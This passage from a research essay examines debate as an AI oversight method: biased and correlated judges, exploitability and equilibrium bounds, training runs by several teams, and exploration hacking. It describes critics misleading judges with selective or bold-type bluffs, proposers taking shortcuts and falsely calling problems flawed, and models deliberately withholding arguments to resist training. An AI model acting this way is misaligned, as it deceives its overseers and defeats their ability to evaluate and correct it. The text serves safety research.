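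Suppose, for example, that half of all solutions are correct, and that 80% of both correct and incorrect solutions skip a step. A skipped step is then no evidence about whether a solution is correct. But if the judge believes that only 20% of correct solutions skip a step, the judge's estimate that the solution is correct falls from 50% to 20% when the critic points one out.

As this example shows, a critic can mislead the judge without saying anything false. This may be part of what happened when Kenton and colleagues' critics won by pointing to steps that really were missing. Capitals and bold type are a different problem, closer to what the 2019 paper calls a "bug" in the judge, because they aren't evidence about mathematics.

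The training runs in that paper also test how quickly debate gets worse as the judge departs from the ideal. They suggest that the proposer's answers stay fairly good as the judge becomes harsher, as long as a correct answer still earns more reward than a wrong one, but get worse quickly once the critic can win whether or not the answer is correct.

Using a jury instead of a single judge helps less when the judges tend to make the same mistakes, as model judges do. If each of three judges is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority is right 78% of the time, and a large enough jury is almost never wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models shared mistakes by letting the share of judges who would get a question right vary from question to question. In this model, if the correlation between two judges' mistakes is 0.5, a majority of three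 judges with 70% accuracy is right only 71% of the time. A jury of any size stays below 73%, because most judges would get the remaining questions wrong.

In the experiment that goes with this model, taking five votes instead of one raised a small judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. This is only weak support, because a judge that is wrong more than half the time is a poor candidate for a jury. Kenton and colleagues' runs are more relevant. Their judge voted eight times on every answer, which is a jury of eight copies, and the proposer without a critic still learned to fool it.

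Taking a majority vote among jurors who share a bias can amplify it. The human judges in Liu and colleagues' study of detective stories were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. So they chose the first speaker's suspect about 60% of the time, whether or not that suspect was guilty. If eleven people with that tendency voted independently, the majority would side with the first speaker about 75% of the time, making the jury more consistent than one person but not more accurate.

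Training makes this harder still, since a critic trained against a jury will learn whatever persuades most of its members. A jury would help most if its members had different weaknesses, for example if they came from different developers or if some were people. It would also reduce random errors, which may be why averaging over many critiques worked so well for Arcadia Alignment.

Another approach is to design a debate that tolerates the judge's mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes one that assumes the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may change some of the judge's answers in whatever way hurts Alice most. If Alice can still win, her case didn't depend on the judge being right about those questions. This resembles the stability premise, except that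 the errors are in the judge's answers rather than the debaters' claims.

The assumption is reasonable for a judge that answers short, neutral questions, but much less so for one that reads the critic's speeches and starts rejecting most of what it sees. Developers could test it by giving the judge only the disputed step, without the rhetoric around it, and measuring how often the judge is wrong.

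### What the theorems allow

Neither the PSPACE theorem nor the guarantee for prover-estimator debate requires an honest critic, so both are consistent with the proposer's answers improving while the critic's speeches become less honest.

If the theorems' premises hold, a correct proposer who plays well wins whatever the critic says, so the bluff can't work. The weak judge in Wells and colleagues' study rejected correct solutions, so at least one premise had failed. The most likely one is that the judge is reliable, though the protocol also differed from the theory because the judge had to assess a whole solution instead of one disputed step. The proposer might also have been able to defend itself better, but it couldn't reply to the critic's last speech.

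The improvement in the proposer's answers is therefore weaker evidence for the theorems than it seems. The invented example shows that answers can improve without an equilibrium, even if the judge is often wrong, as long as right answers do better on average. In Kenton and colleagues' study, most of the improvement also came without a critic. The proposer went from just under 67% to 72.6% with the judge alone, and debate added another two points. The judge's stability is better evidence, because an opponent is supposed to prevent a model from exploiting its judge.

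A final answer can also be correct without being honest. Even after debate training, Kenton and colleagues' proposer took shortcuts and sometimes claimed that problems were flawed.

Developers would discard the critic's speeches after training, but the same model both answered and criticised, so training that improved its answers also taught it to bluff. Kenton and colleagues argue in their announcement that debate matters for alignment because rewarding bad behaviour in training can make a model worse in general. By the same reasoning, rewarding a critic's false accusations might make the model less honest outside debates.

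This would be a problem for *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which relies on the whole system being mostly honest, not only on its first answers being correct. Nobody has shown that the bluffing spreads, and the model may well learn to bluff only when it plays the critic. Using separate models for the two roles would reduce the risk but take twice the memory. A first step that needs fewer resources would be to test the trained model's honesty on ordinary questions and compare it with the same model before training and with one trained without a critic.

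## Whether training reaches the equilibrium the theorems describe

Longer training might eliminate the critics' bluffing seen in the 2026 training runs, or the bluffing might persist. We can't determine which from the theorems, because they apply only to perfect or nearly perfect play, not to two models that stopped improving before reaching it.

The equilibrium premise matters more than the other four. A judge with a blind spot or an argument with an unstable breakdown may spoil the result on only some questions. But if training stops far from equilibrium, the guarantee doesn't apply to any question, even with a perfect judge and perfectly stable arguments.

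### Why a steady win rate proves little

A player's exploitability is the most it could gain by changing its strategy while its opponent's strategy stays the same. At an exact Nash equilibrium, exploitability is zero for both players.

A win rate can be steady even when both players are far from their best replies. Suppose that a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, that Alice always lies about the sum of eight numbers, and that Bob guesses which half to dispute. Alice will win 75% of the debates for as long as both play this way. But Bob could win every debate by doing the sums, which would gain him 0.75, and if he kept guessing, Alice could win every debate by telling the truth, which would gain her 0.25.

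The problem is worse with a million numbers, because Bob catches Alice about once in 524,000 debates and she would gain only about 0.000002 by becoming honest. A researcher who measured only Alice's exploitability would conclude that the pair had practically reached equilibrium, although she lies every time. The researcher has to measure Bob's too, since he could go from losing almost every debate to winning all of them.

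With language models, nobody can search every possible strategy for the best reply, so training a new opponent against a frozen debater gives only a lower bound on the debater's exploitability.

### How close the players have to be

The prover-estimator theorem states how much exploitability it can tolerate. Take an argument of 32 steps that the debaters halve five times, where each claim holds only if both of its halves hold. The depth d is then 5, and the stability parameter ρ is 2, so ρ^(d+1) is 64. If ε is 0.05, the tolerance α must be below 0.05/64, or about 0.0008. In return, the theorem guarantees that Alice answers more than 75% of the questions correctly, since the bound is 1 − 5ε. Here is how the tolerance changes with other values:

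| ρ | Depth | Honest prover's guaranteed reward | Tolerance for over 75% correct | Tolerance for over 95% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.016 | 0.00078 | 0.00016 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.00049 | 0.000024 | 0.0000049 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.00024 | 0.000012 | 0.0000024 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a ρ of 4 for a medical claim that two thirds of the studies support, so the last row isn't far-fetched.

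These numbers are small compared with what the players can win. Alice's reward in the last round alone can be anywhere from -1 to 1, so the tolerance in the first row is less than a thousandth of the largest reward for that round. Multiplying all the rewards by 64 wouldn't help, because the random variation between debates would grow by the same factor.

The same fraction also limits how often the breakdown can be unsuitable. In the first row, the breakdown must be provable on all but about one question in 1,280, and it must be stable just as often.

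Checking whether training has met the tolerance would take many debates. If a researcher compares Alice's average reward with an old Bob and with a newly trained one, and wants a standard error of half the tolerance in the first row, this takes about 130,000 debates with each Bob when Alice's reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 between debates. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes more than three million. Getting training started takes far fewer, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that it needs only on the order of ρ^d debates, or 32 in this example, to get a useful signal.

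An honest Alice earns her guaranteed reward against any Bob, so the researcher doesn't have to search for better Alices. In the first row, the current Alice is right at least 75% of the time if no other Bob does more than 0.0008 better against her than the current Bob, her average reward against the current Bob is at least about 0.0133, and the theorem's other conditions hold.

However, "no other Bob" covers many possible strategies. With two claims per split, and ignoring a constant factor, the theorem allows Bob around five billion queries to Alice's strategy for every bit of the question. This is a worst-case figure, and a Bob that makes far fewer queries might catch most lies. Still, a few training runs that fail to produce a better Bob would be weak evidence that none exists.

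No debate experiment appears to have measured exploitability with anything close to this precision. Arnesen and colleagues' debater beat its earlier self 82.5% of the time, but that measures how much it had improved, not how much a new opponent could gain against it. Even the large training study by Kenton and colleagues has margins of error of about one percentage point on its accuracy figures. The real margins are probably wider because, as the researchers acknowledge, they counted several attempts at the same problem as if they were independent.

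The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so real debaters might still be honest with a tolerance a hundred times larger. Showing that they are would require evidence other than the theorem.

### Debates between neighbouring checkpoints

Kenton and colleagues come closest to testing whether training had settled. They point out that the win rate in self-play can stay stable while both players keep changing their strategies in step with each other. For a run with a 100-word limit on critiques, they therefore used checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. Each proposer debated the critic from its own checkpoint and critics from 5% of the training run earlier and later.

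Later proposers won more often than earlier ones against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training. Later critics did better against a fixed proposer for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither role improved consistently. The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems also levelled off at about 40%, and the team saw no clear sign of the players cycling through the same strategies.

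This is evidence against some kinds of cycling. If the players had been cycling as in rock-paper-scissors, with each stage lasting about 5% of training, later copies would have kept beating slightly earlier opponents, but this apparent progress stopped. The test could still miss a cycle short enough to finish between two checkpoints, or one so slow that little changes in 5% of training.

But a neighbouring checkpoint is a poor substitute for a best reply. It has learned from almost the same debates and opponents, so it probably has the same blind spots. In the game with a million numbers, a Bob who guesses would do no worse than a slightly later Bob who also guesses, so the test would not reveal the problem. This study also used a single model for both roles, so an argument the model never produced as a critic would be missing from every checkpoint.

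Some evidence suggests that the critic could have played better. In early runs with no word limit, it soon won almost every debate. This shows that any claim to have reached equilibrium depends on which replies the developers allow. It doesn't show that the game with a word limit was far from equilibrium, because the critic's winning strategy breaks that game's rules.

The critic's reward also levelled off early, although the experiment with the true answers had shown that the model could learn to recognise correct solutions. The critic may therefore have stopped improving because it could learn too little from the judge's verdicts, rather than because it had nothing left to learn. The experiment with the true answers didn't measure exploitability either, because its critic received a different reward and faced solutions from a fixed copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than from the proposer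 trained through debate.

A direct test for this run would be to train a new critic against the final proposer, with the same word limit and judge. If the new critic won many more debates by exposing wrong answers, that would mean training had stopped too early. If it won them by getting the judge to reject right answers, that would mean the judge was unreliable.

The training schedule may matter as well. In the theory, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob replies to it, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Alice then always trains against a Bob whose strategy is close to the best reply to hers. Kenton and colleagues instead trained both roles at once, splitting each batch about evenly between them.

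### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou followed the recommended schedule when they trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. They started with separate copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as the prover and the estimator, and later tried versions with three and eight billion parameters. The questions came from the QuALITY reading test, and each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. A stronger language model served as the oracle, deciding the small claims at the end by majority vote over several checks.

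They trained the estimator on every iteration to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0). An estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0. They trained the prover with reinforcement learning on every fifth iteration, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated, and its accuracy stayed near 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities close to 50% throughout, even though it could read the whole story.

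Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game and gradient-based training. They write in their abstract that the players settled into degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator, or into uninformative equilibria. The results don't support this description very well, because the prover hardly changed and so hadn't learned to exploit anything.

A simpler explanation is that the prover probably received too few updates to learn a difficult game. It was updated once every five iterations, so it received at most 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations, and the penalty pulled it back toward its starting point each time. The eight-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations, which is enough for 24 prover updates.

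The game's incentives are also unlikely to explain the estimator's failure, because Guan and Hou didn't use them to train it. In the theory, Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and he learns the truth only about the final claim. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator directly on the oracle's labels for the smaller claims. That should have been easier, but it requires information that oversight is supposed to do without. If a small model can't learn to assess these claims even with the answers available, it probably lacks the ability, or the claims are too muddled to assess.

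Guan and Hou acknowledge that their models were small, their debates were shallow, and their training didn't reward breakdowns that made sense. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments, even though the protocol is meant to defeat them. These limitations are hard to reconcile with their diagnosis of a structural failure. The paper also reports no final accuracy on the reading questions, so it can't show whether debate helped or hurt.

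Its account of earlier work is also worth checking. The reference list credits *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* to Michael, Shlegeris and Perez, but Michael, Mahdi and five others wrote it. The error doesn't affect the experiment.

The study shows that giving small models the rules and rewards of prover-estimator debate isn't enough to make them play it. Guan and Hou suggest a sensible order for future attempts: make the oracle's labels reliable, get coherent breakdowns by prompting, train the estimator on those breakdowns, and only then train the two players against each other.

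### Learning before anyone is credible

Debate also has a bootstrapping problem, because a player isn't rewarded for playing well until its opponent is competent. In the arithmetic game, the judge has reason to believe the halves Alice states only because Bob would attack a false one. At the start of training Bob can't do that, so the judge has no particular reason to believe them, even when they are true.

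Suppose the judge sides with whoever seems more likely to be right. If Alice honestly breaks her total into parts, she gives the judge more claims it can't verify and Bob more to attack. She may do just as well by stating the total and refusing to explain it. Honest decomposition doesn't increase her reward at this stage, so training doesn't reinforce it.

Strict rules solve part of the problem. If Alice has to split every total and loses when the judge finds a false sum, she can't get away with a bare assertion. But her reward for honesty still depends on how good Bob is. The table shows how often he catches a lie if Alice always puts the whole error into one half:

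| How often Bob picks the false half at each split | Lies caught with 8 numbers | Lies caught with about a million numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 25% | 0.0002% |
| 70% | 49% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 81% | 14% |
| 99% | 98% | 83% |

With a million numbers, Bob can get much better at choosing and still almost never win. If he picks correctly 70% of the time at each split, he catches about one lie in 900. Because he is so rarely rewarded, he has little to learn from, and Alice has little reason to stop lying. Both could stay stuck for a very long time while the win rate looks stable.

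The table also suggests that starting with short debates would help. With eight numbers, even a guessing Bob wins a quarter of the debates against a liar, so both players get a clear signal from the beginning. Once Bob is reliable on short sums, the judge can treat an unchallenged claim in a slightly longer debate as one that Alice could have defended. The designers can then lengthen the debates gradually. This works for sums because Bob needs the same skill at every length. It is less clear that a critic who can find mistakes in a short proof could find the weak part of a long research project.

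Prover-estimator debate reduces the problem by rewarding Alice in every round, not just at the end. But she earns these rewards by predicting Bob's errors, and an untrained Bob makes errors of all kinds. If his probabilities are inconsistent in a predictable way, she can earn rewards without knowing anything about the question.

Kenton and colleagues' experiments largely avoided this difficulty. Their judge could solve about two thirds of the problems alone, so a correct solution tended to earn more than a wrong one from the first step, even with a poor critic. The weakened judge is a better test, and debate still trained the proposer fairly well there, though that judge could read the entire solution. Guan and Hou's players look much more like a pair that never began to improve, with claims that made little sense and probabilities near 50%, but their small models and short training could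 have produced the same result.

### Models that avoid what training would reward

So far, the players have failed to find better strategies because they lacked the ability or the incentive. A model might also avoid them deliberately. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that a model tries, so a model could resist training by holding back the behaviour that training would reinforce, a tactic called exploration hacking.

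The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute gives the example of debaters who don't use certain good counterarguments because they don't want people to know about them. The proposer's false claims would then survive, and the win rate would stabilise. Tests against neighbouring checkpoints would not reveal the problem, because every copy would avoid the same arguments. The debaters would seem to have reached equilibrium even though at least one of them could have made a better reply.

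Some early experimental evidence suggests that debate could be vulnerable to deliberate underperformance. In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that training removed this behavior more slowly when judges were weaker or debates were longer. This is awkward for debate, because its purpose is to let weak judges supervise strong models, and the theory relies on long debates to do it.

Brown and colleagues deliberately gave the models the tendency to underperform, so the result doesn't show that models would resist debate training of their own accord. In the experiment on longer debates, the models weren't very good at underperforming. The researchers also used small models on question-answering tasks and didn't test realistic countermeasures. They consider the work initial evidence that the problem may be more serious in debate than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

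### What an exploration guarantee would require

The safety case for an AI research agent depends on ruling this out. UK AISI divides the claim that training has reached equilibrium into three parts: an equilibrium exists for models with realistic computing power, training has reached a local equilibrium, and that local equilibrium is also an approximate global one. An equilibrium is local if neither player can gain from a small change of strategy, and global if neither can gain from any change.

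A mathematical proof can support the existence claim. For the claim about a local equilibrium, UK AISI proposes checking that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. Kenton and colleagues' test with neighbouring checkpoints is fairly good evidence of this sort.

The claim about a global equilibrium has much less support. UK AISI notes that computers can find the equilibrium efficiently in games small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between language models is too large for that. Training might get stuck at a local optimum. It might also take impractically long, for instance if a model knows an answer from experience but struggles to turn that knowledge into a step-by-step argument. UK AISI thinks exploration hacking is the main danger, but describes this as mostly a hunch and leaves the space for supporting evidence blank.

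To fill the gap, the safety case calls for an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. UK AISI says that nobody yet knows how to get a robust one. Its proposals include the following:

- Train the critic further while keeping the proposer fixed. If the proposer's reward doesn't fall much, the critic probably wasn't missing an easy win.
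- Take many samples from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate how much reward is available to a model that explores properly.
- Train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Build models that hold back on purpose, and check whether a proposed technique makes them stop.
- Examine the model's internal workings for signs that it stopped improving because it failed to explore.

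Further training of the critic is the most practical of these, since it is the same as the exploitability test. But the critic may be holding back too, particularly if it is a copy of the proposer. If the proposer's reward stays high, its answers may be right, or both models may be avoiding the same counterargument. Using critics from several developers would make the second explanation less likely. Using a trusted model as the critic would also help, although a weaker one may not be able to find the best arguments even with thousands of samples.

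Researchers can check the test itself using models trained to hold back. They could train a critic to avoid a known winning argument, then see whether the test finds that argument. If it doesn't, its failure to find withheld arguments in a real system is very weak evidence that there are none. Success would be encouraging, but a capable model might hide its abilities better than one trained to do so. UK AISI expects that methods based only on behaviour won't be enough, and that developers will need new ways of looking inside the models.

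For the 32-step example, convincing evidence might have three parts: several independently trained critics each gain no more than 0.0008 against the final proposer, the proposer's reward stays above 0.0133, and a test reliably finds planted arguments. Nobody has attempted anything close to this. A less strict version that looked for gains of five or ten percentage points is feasible now and could show that a pair of debaters is far from equilibrium.

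Even if training were guaranteed to reach the equilibrium, the outcome would still depend on the quality of the judge. UK AISI points out that more exploration doesn't necessarily improve the outcome if the reward is bad.
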